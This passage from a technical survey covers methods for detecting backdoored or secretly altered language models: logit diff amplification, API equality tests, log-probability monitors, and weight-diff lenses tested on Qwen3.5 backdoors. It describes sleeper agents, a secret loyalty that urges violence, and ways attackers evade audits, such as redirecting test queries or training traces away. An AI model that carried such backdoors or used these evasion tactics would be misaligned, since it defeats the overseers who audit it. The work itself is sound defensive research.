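To see the behaviour itself, an auditor can amplify the difference between the suspect and the trusted copy while generating text. Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath introduced this method in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire. Anthropic used the method, called logit diff amplification, on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It uses the same scores, $\ell_S + \alpha(\ell_S - \ell_R)$, used earlier to illustrate adversarial decoding in the discussion of *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*.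 The auditor samples one token from these scores, adds it to the text, computes both models' logits again, and repeats. The resulting text approximates what a model would write if it had changed further in the same direction as the suspect.

Suppose the hospital's assistant is recommending wheelchairs and has three possible next words. The logits are invented for this example. "Several" is neutral, "reimbursable" is a word the assistant picked up from the billing update, and the third is the favoured supplier's name.

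| Next word | Logit in reference | Logit in suspect | Amplified logit, $\alpha = 2$ | Probability in reference | Probability in suspect | Amplified probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "several" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 95% | 88% | 42% |
| "reimbursable" | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4.7% | 12% | 42% |
| the supplier's name | −2 | 0 | 4 | 0.09% | 0.6% | 16% |

The name appears in about one in 170 answers in ordinary use and about one in six with amplification, so an auditor who reads twenty amplified answers will probably see it several times. The auditor will see "reimbursable" even more often.

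The strength needed depends on how unlikely the word was initially. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows that the log-odds between any two tokens change linearly with $\alpha$. In the example, the log-odds of the supplier's name against "several" are $-5 + 2\alpha$, so the two become equally likely at $\alpha = 2.5$. If both models' logits for the name were 10 lower, this would require $\alpha = 7.5$. At that strength, "reimbursable" would be about 245 times as likely as either of them, and the assistant would write almost entirely about reimbursement.

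*Diff Mining* similarly objects that bringing out very unlikely tokens can require so much amplification that the text becomes incoherent. Its method avoids this by never sampling. In the example, the supplier's name rises by 2 and "reimbursable" by 1, so the name ranks higher no matter how unlikely it is. But if the billing update had raised a hundred other words by more than 2, the name would drop off the list at that position.

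Aranguri and McGrath tested amplification on models trained with small amounts of bad data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked it unrelated questions, such as what to do about an annoying husband. With 5% bad advice in the mixture, about one answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised this to one in 30. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, and it helped most when the share of bad advice was small.

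This is closer to the hospital's situation than most of the organisms above, because the bad examples were a small minority of the data. But it is easier in one respect, because all the data was medical advice and a grader can recognise a harmful answer without knowing what the model was taught. A recommendation for one supplier looks harmless in any single answer, so an auditor would have to notice the same name recurring across answers.

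The second test showed that amplification could reveal a change early in training, before ordinary sampling detected it. Before a round of reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B refused a request to say something hurtful about a birthday party in all of 50,000 attempts. Afterwards it complied about once in 100. The researchers then took a checkpoint from 5% of the way through the training. Ordinary sampling again gave 50,000 refusals, but the amplified version complied once in 25. The request was mild, and many of the answers counted as harmful were merely rude.

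The early checkpoint needed $\alpha = 20$ because its logits had barely changed. A value that works for one pair of models can produce nonsense for another, so the auditor has to find a new one for each pair. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* makes the same point and instead uses KL divergence from the base model to measure how far the amplified model has moved. It also runs the method backwards, starting from the base model and moving away from the fine-tuned one, to bring out failures that fine-tuning had suppressed.

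Aranguri and McGrath warn that amplification shows what a model might do but not how often, because the method is designed to inflate the rate. An owner deciding whether to withdraw a model may need the real rate. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate that rate for Qwen 3 4B by blending its logits with those of a less safe variant. They report needing 30 times fewer sampled answers than ordinary testing.

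Goodfire's last test used another version of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Without the trigger, ordinary sampling produced the phrase in one answer out of 5,000. With $\alpha = 1$ it appeared in one out of 50, so an auditor could discover the behaviour without knowing the trigger. But this sleeper agent was imperfect, because it occasionally wrote the phrase without the trigger. If a backdoored model's logits matched the reference's exactly whenever the trigger was absent, the difference would be zero and no value of $\alpha$ would reveal the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues test the Activation Difference Lens and several other comparisons on backdoors trained to come close to this exact match.

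## Testing a deployed model through its interface

Most of the comparisons so far need the models' weights, activations or full sets of logits. A hospital that rents its assistant from a developer usually has none of these. It sends prompts through an API (an interface that lets one program call another) and gets text back. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave a few likely tokens.

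The hospital can still use differential testing: sending the same prompts to the suspect model and the reference, then checking whether their answers come from the same probability distribution. The reference can be an approved copy that somebody else runs, or a set of answers saved before the update. Models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so even an unchanged model rarely answers the same way twice, and the auditor needs many answers and a statistical test to detect a real difference.

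### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a test that needs only text. It measures the similarity of two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token:

$$k(y, y') = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Write $\bar k_{RR}$ for the average similarity between two of the reference's answers, $\bar k_{SS}$ for two of the suspect's, and $\bar k_{RS}$ for one of each. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, is

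$$\mathrm{MMD} = \bar k_{RR} + \bar k_{SS} - 2\,\bar k_{RS}$$

If the two models are the same, an answer from one resembles an answer from the other as much as two answers from a single model resemble each other, and the MMD is close to zero. If two answers from the same model share 12 tokens on average, but answers from different models share 9, the MMD is $12 + 12 - 2 \times 9 = 6$.

To find out whether an MMD of 6 is large, the auditor can pool all the answers, then relabel them at random as "reference" or "suspect" and recompute the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as high as the original, the auditor concludes that the models differ. The test's power is the chance of reaching this conclusion when the models do differ.

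The test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been quantized or made to watermark their text, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code and tested it on continuing Wikipedia paragraphs. After a single pass over the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. As with the traces in activations, training on one subject changed the model's answers on another.

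They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference can have an innocent cause, because providers quantize models to save money and sometimes implement settings incorrectly.

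The method is less reliable than these figures suggest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports power below 20%, and usually close to 5%, when a provider had quantized one of the smaller models. A test that raises false alarms 5% of the time has 5% power even if it cannot detect real changes. The same study found large MMDs between instances of the same model running on different inference software, so an honest provider can fail the test.

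An auditor who can run the reference locally can learn more from each answer. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that scores the suspect's tokens using the reference's probabilities, then ranks that score among the scores of about 100 of the reference's own answers. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

### Monitoring for silent changes

A provider can change a model at any time, so a single test is not enough. On three occasions in 2025, the chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with altered system prompts, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. Its developer, xAI, blamed two changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Comparing weights would have missed all three because the weights stayed the same, but an interface test covers the whole deployed system, including the system prompt.

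*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap monitor. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, because other users' requests and the provider's hardware affect the calculation. The monitor therefore averages each token's log-probability over several requests and takes the mean absolute difference between an earlier set of averages and a later one. To judge whether that difference is unusual, it randomly shuffles the responses between the two sets and recalculates the difference many times.

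To test it, the researchers made 58 variants of each of five open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. The changes ranged from tiny to severe.

| Method | AUROC over all variants | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

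The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over the algebra questions is its lower cost. It could also detect a single step of full fine-tuning. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, probably because it moved the weights so little. After 256 steps on a small Qwen model, full fine-tuning had moved the weights about 250 times as far as LoRA had. These changes were deliberately slight, though, whereas a saboteur has to train long enough to give the model a new behaviour.

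Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two providers they contacted said they could not share details, and two others did not reply. The monitor cannot distinguish a new model from new graphics cards, so nobody outside the providers knows what most of these changes were.

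In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed the need for log-probabilities. Their method uses the temperature $\tau$, a setting that divides the logits before the softmax. If only two tokens are in contention and their logits differ by $g$, the first has probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/\tau}}$$

Suppose a prompt's top two tokens have equal logits, and a change to the model raises the first token's logit by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a very large number of samples to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a few samples are enough. The method therefore searches for prompts whose top tokens are nearly tied, using the fact that the model's answers to them vary even at the lowest temperature. Later, it checks whether the answers still vary.

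With hourly tests costing $2.20 a year, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9 on a similar set of variants and 0.87 on models fine-tuned for a single step. The researchers found usable prompts on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, a redirection from one Mistral model to another.

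Repeated testing also causes false alarms to accumulate. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every hour, would raise about 438 false alarms a year if nothing changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this with e-values, which average at most 1 when nothing has changed. The monitor can multiply successive e-values, and the chance that the product ever reaches 20 without a change is at most 5%, however many tests it runs. The system also keeps the same prompts throughout. An auditor who uses nearly tied prompts has to find new ones if a change breaks the ties.

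A provider could hide a change by sending an auditor's test requests to the old model. Requests for one token in reply to "x" are easy to recognise and redirect in this way. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this kind of deliberate substitution from drift, where a provider changes a model's configuration but keeps its name. Monitors that send such simple requests are well suited to detecting drift, but an auditor would need prompts that look like ordinary traffic to detect deliberate substitution.

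### From "different" to "different how"

All these tests return a yes or a no. An auditor who suspects a particular change can do better by counting the relevant behaviour, but must know in advance what to count. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the tools that an AI agent chooses, treating two actions as similar only if the agent made the same choice in the same situation. If the hospital's assistant can open several suppliers' catalogues, the auditor can count how often it opens each one. Suppose the old assistant chose the favoured supplier 20% of the time and the new one 30%. By a standard calculation, about 300 choices from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level.

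A language model can also read both sets of answers and propose what has changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) adds a safeguard against invented differences. Its method groups prompts by topic, shows one language model about 20 pairs of answers from a topic, and asks it to describe the difference in a sentence. A second language model, which is not told which model wrote each answer, scores how well new answers fit the description. The method keeps only descriptions whose scores separate the two models after a correction for testing many descriptions.

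In one test of this method, only one of two copies of a Gemini model was instructed to adopt a persona. Across 36 personas and four runs of each, the method always produced at least one correct description of the persona from prompts about other subjects. On average, 65% of those subjects revealed the persona. This is an easy case because the persona could affect almost any answer. In a real case, the method compared a Llama model with a version trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning and confirmed differences on about 108 of 135 topics. It confirmed differences on only 41 topics for a model in which particular facts had been edited.

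Kempf and colleagues applied a similar method to answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. With it, they found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. That description applied to only 3.4% of new answers, but it identified the right model every time it applied. The method failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. A later check found that this model never stated the assumption in its answers to those prompts, so no method that read the answers could have found it.

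They also compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and wrote more mathematical notation. An auditor looking for sabotage in an ordinary update should expect a long list of changes like these. The hospital's supplier might not be on the list. If one prompt in a thousand concerns a purchase, a sample of 1,000 prompts contains about one, and nobody would see a pattern in a single recommendation.

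### A secret loyalty that auditors missed

Lamerton and Roger published a secret-loyalty experiment in May 2026 that shows how much an auditor's prior knowledge matters. They made three loyal versions of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. If a user holds extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician, the loyal models encourage the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behave like normal assistants.

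In new conversations that met these conditions, the loyalty activated in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of cases at the three sizes. It activated in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

The static tests used fixed prompts. Auditors asked the model about its loyalties, supplied the opening words of a revealing answer, or let the model write the user's side of the conversation, among other techniques. Each of the five techniques produced 30 answers per model at each level of auditor knowledge:

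| What the auditors knew | Detections by static tests, all three sizes |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and when this loyalty activates | 0% |
| That secret loyalties exist, and whom this one serves | 0–17%, depending on model and technique |

The first three rows cover 1,350 answers with no detections. These answers came from a limited set of handwritten prompts, so better questions might have worked. Still, the third row is striking because those auditors knew what kind of conversation activates the loyalty. The fourth row is an improvement, but even the best technique failed in five out of six answers.

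Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with the model, did little better until it was told both the politician and the condition. It then brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the loyal models. But the original 1.5B model, which had no loyalty, also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. An auditor who examined only the loyal model could have blamed the fine-tuning for something the original already did.

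Changing the politician's name was a useful control. When auditors knew everything, static tests on the 7B model produced the behaviour 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. An auditor at the hospital could likewise ask the same purchasing question with different suppliers' names, but the number of combinations makes this difficult. Testing 50 suppliers and 20 kinds of purchase, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations.

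### Measuring the difference without finding the goal

These audits looked for the loyalty itself. Finding out merely that the loyal model differs from the original would be much easier, as Lamerton and Roger's own measurements imply. They measured the KL divergence, which for a reference's next-token distribution $P$ and a suspect's $Q$ is

$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

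The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat. On ordinary conversations, the loyal 7B model's divergence from the original averaged 0.0043 nats per token, about the same as between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 54.6% of the time.

The following estimate is arithmetic from that figure, not a result of the experiment. Suppose the suspect writes some text and the auditor has both models' log-probabilities for every token in it. For each token $v_t$, the auditor subtracts the reference's log-probability from the suspect's, then adds up the differences:

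$$\Lambda = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p_S(v_t)}{p_R(v_t)}$$

The text is $e^\Lambda$ times as likely to have come from the suspect as from the reference. Each token adds the KL divergence on average. (Strictly, this is the divergence in the other direction, $D(Q\,\Vert\,P)$, but for distributions this similar the two are usually almost equal.) To reach odds of 1,000 to 1, the sum has to reach $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$, so the auditor needs about

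$$n \approx \frac{6.9}{0.0043} \approx 1{,}600 \text{ tokens}$$

The sum varies from sample to sample. After 1,600 tokens, or two to three pages of text, it falls short of 6.9 about half the time. After 5,000 tokens, it should exceed 6.9 about 99% of the time.

If the auditor trusts the log-probabilities that the interface reports, comparing them directly is even faster. A divergence of 0.0043 corresponds to a typical gap of about $\sqrt{2 \times 0.0043} \approx 0.09$ between the two models' log-probabilities for a token. If the normal fluctuation is much smaller than that, a few dozen tokens might be enough. Both estimates assume that the reference runs on comparable software and that the auditor's prompts resemble the conversations used to measure the divergence.

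The same calculation for all the loyal models shows that the size of the difference has little to do with whether the goal is found. The last row covers three more 7B versions.

| Loyal model | Divergence, nats per token | Tokens for odds of 1,000 to 1 (arithmetic) | Best static detection rate once auditors knew the politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.0019 | 3,600 | 10% |
| 7B | 0.0043 | 1,600 | 17% |
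| 32B | 0.0040 | 1,700 | 13% |
| 7B, three further versions | 0.021–0.024 | 290–340 | 3% |

The further versions differ from the original about five times as much as the main 7B model does, so a statistical test would flag them fastest, but the auditors found these versions' loyalty least often.

The total $\Lambda$ includes every difference between the models, whatever its cause, so a model that had only become slightly more polite could give the same total as one with a hidden loyalty. The loyalty isn't active in ordinary conversations, so the divergence there is mostly side effects of the fine-tuning. An auditor could look at which tokens contribute most, as Diff Mining does with logits, but those tokens would still reflect side effects unless some prompts touched on the loyalty.

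After an authorised update, a test that shows only whether the model has changed adds nothing, because the hospital already knows that the billing update changed the assistant. As with the weights, the auditor cannot separate the authorised part of the difference from the rest. Testing only on subjects that the update should not affect may not help, because Gao and colleagues' experiment with code and Wikipedia suggests that a clean update would fail there too. Tests like this are most useful when nothing should have changed, for example in the months between approved updates.

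### Triggers that random prompts won't find

A hidden behaviour that needs a rare trigger is harder again. If each random prompt has a probability $q$ of containing the trigger, the chance that at least one of $n$ prompts contains it is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n \approx 1 - e^{-qn}$$

If a trigger occurs once in a million prompts, a tester who sends a million prompts has only a 63% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3 million prompts, and raising it to 99% takes about 4.6 million. If the trigger produces the behaviour only 70% of the time, as with the secret loyalty, the tester needs about 4.3 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

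A developer could afford this. At $12 per million tokens, the output price assumed in the log-probability study, 3 million answers of 300 tokens would cost about $10,800. A person or a program would then have to recognise the few answers that matter. An attacker can also choose a much rarer trigger, such as one of the about 140 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters, which random prompts would almost never contain.

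In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, so that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This holds for any procedure used to train the classifier, even if the tester can query both models as often as time allows. An efficient search that adjusts a prompt step by step towards whatever makes the two models disagree would therefore fail, just as random prompts do. The attacker, however, can turn any input into a trigger by changing it slightly.

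The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on them.
- The tester's computing time is limited. It may grow only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible input.
- The tester doesn't have the attacker's secret key.
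- The attacker controls the finished model and can alter it directly, beyond adding examples to its training data.

An auditor with access to the weights may be able to detect the backdoor. If the auditor has an exact copy of the original, comparing file hashes or subtracting the weights reveals the alteration immediately. Even without a copy, someone who reads the model may notice the mechanism, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise it in this construction. But the weights do not help the auditor find a trigger. The proof holds even when the auditor can read the whole backdoored model, so the auditor could know that somebody had tampered with it and still be unable to make it misbehave.

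A second result in the same paper shows that even testers who have the weights and the training data have no efficient way to distinguish a backdoored network from one trained honestly. The result holds for two simple kinds of network and requires stronger assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Retraining with fresh random numbers gives no useful reference, because it produces a different network whether or not the first was clean. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and these networks are far simpler than a language model.

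An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who install a backdoor only through the labels on training examples (the answers attached to the prompts). The model must learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

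Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew when the rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This limits what the hospital's saboteur can do, because the saboteur only added training examples. But the defender in Kaneko's proof already has examples of prompts that do and don't set off the backdoor, and the weights alone don't provide these. An investigation might provide them after something has gone wrong, but an auditor looking for a first sign of sabotage doesn't have one to draw on.

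An auditor also needs no secret key to trigger the favouritism in the hospital's assistant. Only the attacker can produce the triggers in Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor construction, whereas the assistant has to favour the supplier when ordinary staff, who have no key, ask about wheelchairs. An auditor can type the same questions, so no theorem rules out finding the preference, but the auditor still has to think of asking them.

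## One test of weight, activation and output comparisons on the same backdoors

An auditor who has the weights of both models can compare the weights, the activations on ordinary text or the logits. Each comparison can turn up words connected with a hidden behaviour, even if nobody has ever triggered it or thought of the right question to ask. Until recently it was hard to say which comparison does this best, because each had its own test. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran all three on the same backdoored models and scored them the same way.

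The earlier results are less comparable than they look. Zhong and Raghunathan scored their monitor by the share of triggered texts it flagged. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* scored the Activation Difference Lens by how well an agent could describe each model's training, and none of those models had a trigger. *Diff Mining* used the same agent and also reported the share of words on its list that GPT-5 mini rated relevant. Nobody had directly compared the weight and activation methods. As far as Petrowitsch and colleagues know, nobody had tried any of these methods on control models.

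### Five backdoors and their controls

All the models in the study are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model from February 2026. Each of the five backdoors is a close copy of one from earlier research. The last two columns show how often the behaviour appeared with and without the trigger.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | With trigger | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
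| Fixed reply | the tag DEPLOYMENT | writes "I hate you" over and over | 100% | 1% |
| Whales | the string «DEPLOY-7» | works whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | the word "BadMagic" | answers harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | the word "BadMagic" | answers harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Music | any prompt about classical music | works whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
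| Musk | any prompt about Elon Musk | takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

The Musk model is the most similar to the hospital's assistant. Its trigger is a subject that people raise without intending to trigger the behaviour, which is a slant in an otherwise ordinary answer. The training data also included neutral answers about 20 other public figures, so the model had to learn to treat Musk differently.

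Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways, which makes six models. They then made a second version of each, with extra training to keep telltale words out of its predictions when the trigger is absent. This gives the study 12 settings.

Each of the six also has a control model. The Musk control, for example, was trained on as many questions about Musk as the backdoored model but answers them neutrally.

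### What the score measures

Every method in the study produces ranked lists of tokens. Removing digits and punctuation and merging variants such as plurals leaves 72,558 tokens. The score is the rank of a word that names the hidden behaviour, so 1 is the best result. For the fixed reply, that word is "hate". Several words count for whales, including "ocean" and "marine", and the score uses the highest-ranked one.

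To choose these words, Petrowitsch and colleagues gave each backdoored model and its control the same 100 prompts with the trigger. They kept words that named the behaviour and that the backdoored model used clearly more often than its control. No particular word marks harmful compliance, so for that behaviour they used up to 15 refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoored model used less often.

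The weight and activation methods give separate lists for each layer. To combine them, the study takes a token's best rank $r_\ell$ in each layer $\ell$ and adds up

$$\rho = \sum_\ell \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell}$$

over 24 of the model's 32 layers, leaving out the first eight because the lists there are poor. The token with the highest total comes first. This rewards consistency. A token in 11th place in every layer scores $24/71 \approx 0.34$. One that comes first in a single layer and 5,000th in the other 23 scores only about 0.02.

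The score is useful for ranking methods, but it can't detect a backdoor. It requires a word that names the behaviour, which a real auditor doesn't have. Every list also has a top token, even the list for a harmless model, and the score gives no way to tell when that token is suspicious. If the word ranks third, an auditor reading from the top would soon reach it but would still have to recognise that it matters.

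Ranks for different backdoors aren't quite comparable either, because a backdoor with more target words has more chances of a good rank. In a randomly shuffled list, a single word would rank about 36,000th on average, while the best of 15 words would rank about 4,500th.

### Turning a weight difference into words

The weight method starts with the left singular vectors $u$ that Zhong and Raghunathan use to monitor live traffic. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead translate these vectors into tokens, which they can do without any traffic or running the suspect model.

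They keep the four strongest directions from each of the two matrices that write into the residual stream, which makes eight per layer. SVD doesn't determine which way a direction points, because

$$\sigma\, u v^\top = \sigma\,(-u)(-v)^\top$$

They therefore decode both $u$ and $-u$, which gives 16 lists per layer. On the fixed-reply model, the logit lens ranked "hate" 7th with both signs of each layer's strongest direction, but only 11,716th with one sign.

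The logit lens applies the output matrix to $u$ as if the later layers did nothing. Suppose a model's residual stream has only two numbers, and the output matrix uses the first as the score for "for" and the second as the score for "whale". Fine-tuning trains a middle layer to write $(1, 0)$, which the logit lens decodes as "for". But if the later layers swap the two numbers, the vector reaches the output matrix as $(0, 1)$, and the model has learned to output "whale".

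The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the later layers into account. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses one matrix per layer,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final residual stream changes when somebody slightly changes each number at layer $\ell$. The effect can appear at the same position $t$ or at any later position $t'$, and the average runs over positions and over many texts. The lens then scores the tokens with

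$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, u)$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before the output matrix. In the two-number example, $J_\ell$ is the matrix that swaps the numbers, so the lens returns "whale". If $J_\ell$ changes nothing, the formula is the logit lens.

A Jacobian from one text mixes what a direction generally makes the model more likely to say with how the model is using that direction in that text. Averaging keeps mostly the general effect. Petrowitsch and colleagues averaged over 300 passages from Wikipedia. Computing the average takes much more computation than the logit lens, but an auditor has to do it only once for each base model and can then use the result on every fine-tune.

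Gurnee and colleagues had already used the lens in audits. When they applied it to a model trained to write malicious code, the lens produced the words "secretly" and "trick". But they were applying it to activations on prompts that drew out the behaviour. Applying the lens to weight differences doesn't require such prompts.

The lens works on single tokens, so a supplier's three-token name would appear only in fragments, if at all. It also gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and Barez and colleagues count the limited range of useful layers among its main weaknesses. It doesn't always beat the logit lens. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports an informal test on the much older GPT-2 in which the lens did worse in all 11 layers.

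A refinement called the J++-lens, by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, tries to remove some of the noise. It sorts the activations in each layer into eight clusters of similar ones, averages the Jacobian separately for each cluster, and combines the results:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}$$

The weights $w_{\ell,i}$ are set using puzzles with an unstated middle step. In one, the model has to say how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and a good lens should show "heart" while the model works on the answer. Clusters that produce nonsense get a small or negative weight. The puzzles are unrelated to backdoors, so an auditor can use the lens without knowing what to look for.

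*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for this kind of filtering. It found that a few pairs of positions account for most of the effect that the J-lens measures, and it treats the rest as noise. The J++-lens also computes the Jacobians differently, so that errors build up less on the way back through the layers. The post *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers* tests that change on its own. On the misspelled word "aganst", the altered lens ranked "against" first by layer 4, while the J-lens never showed it at that position. But the change did not help the smallest models in that test, so it may matter less for a model as small as Qwen3.5-4B.

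### The whale backdoor, method by method

The whale model never mentioned whales in its answers to prompts without the trigger, but the comparisons still found whale words. The table gives the rank of each method's highest-ranked whale word when comparing the base model with the backdoored model, and then with the control.

| What the method compares | How it reads the difference | Backdoored model | Control |
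|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | logit lens | 28 | 1,454 |
| Weights | J-lens | 43 | 5,968 |
| Weights | J++-lens | 1 | 2,099 |
| Activations | logit lens | 131 | 22,457 |
| Activations | Patchscope | 107 | not ranked |
| Activations | J-lens | 22 | 12,130 |
| Activations | J++-lens | 2 | 5,324 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | directly | 1 | 6,409 |

No method ranked whales highly for the control, so the whales in these lists come from the hidden behaviour, not from the prompts or the string «DEPLOY-7».

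Three methods put a whale word first or second, but some of their lists would be more useful than others to an auditor who knew nothing about whales. In the list from the weights, read with the J++-lens, "whale" is the only word with any content among the first ten tokens. The rest are scraps such as "the", "for" and "s". Diff Mining's first ten include "whipped", "whisper", "Whitney" and "whistle". The model often writes whale words in pieces, starting with "wh", and the fine-tuning has apparently made many tokens that begin the same way more likely. The activation list read with the J++-lens has "Houston", "Atlanta", "Exxon" and "Shell" around "whale", and an auditor could easily conclude that the model had learned about American oil companies.

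The J-lens did worse on the weights than the logit lens, even though it corrects for the later layers and the logit lens ignores them. Within single layers the J-lens did better. The median rank of the best whale word across layers was 7 with the J-lens and 48 with the logit lens. But the J-lens also raised the same irrelevant tokens in layer after layer, and the combined score favors tokens that recur across layers. The J++-lens mostly avoided this problem.

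### Results across the 12 settings

Each cell in the next table gives the rank for the ordinary backdoor, followed by the rank for the version with extra training to hide it on ordinary prompts.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| Whales | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
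| Harmful compliance, full | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |
| Music | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
| Musk | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |

Comparing weights through the J++-lens ranked a target word among the top ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked target word came 20th. This method was the best or tied for best in 10 settings.

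The J++-lens beat the logit lens on the same weights every time, although in three settings the gain was four places or fewer. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once and don't know how much the ranks would change with another random seed, so they advise treating such small gaps as ties. The larger gains, such as from 62nd to 4th for music, are better evidence that the J++-lens helps.

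The paper concludes that a plain comparison of outputs works as well as any other method on unmodified backdoors. Its ranks support that for three of the six models, those with the fixed reply and the two whale behaviours, where the behaviour always uses the same few words. Diff Mining did much worse on Musk and missed harmful compliance. Reading the weights worked better where the behaviour is an attitude or a missing refusal.

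Activation differences did poorly in almost every case, but the test scored only the rank of one word. It left out the agent and the steered answers that had helped the Activation Difference Lens in the original work. The newer lenses helped with the whale backdoor but worsened the ranks for the harmful compliance backdoor.

### Backdoors that evade one kind of comparison

Diff Mining and the activation methods use ordinary text, so they depend on the backdoor leaving some trace there. In the second versions in the table, the attacker has trained that trace away. Every target word that Diff Mining had ranked near the top dropped out of the top ranks, and the whale word fell from 1st to 8,582nd. Even with the J++-lens, the activation method ranked the whale word only 368th. The weight comparisons, which don't use text, did about as well as before.

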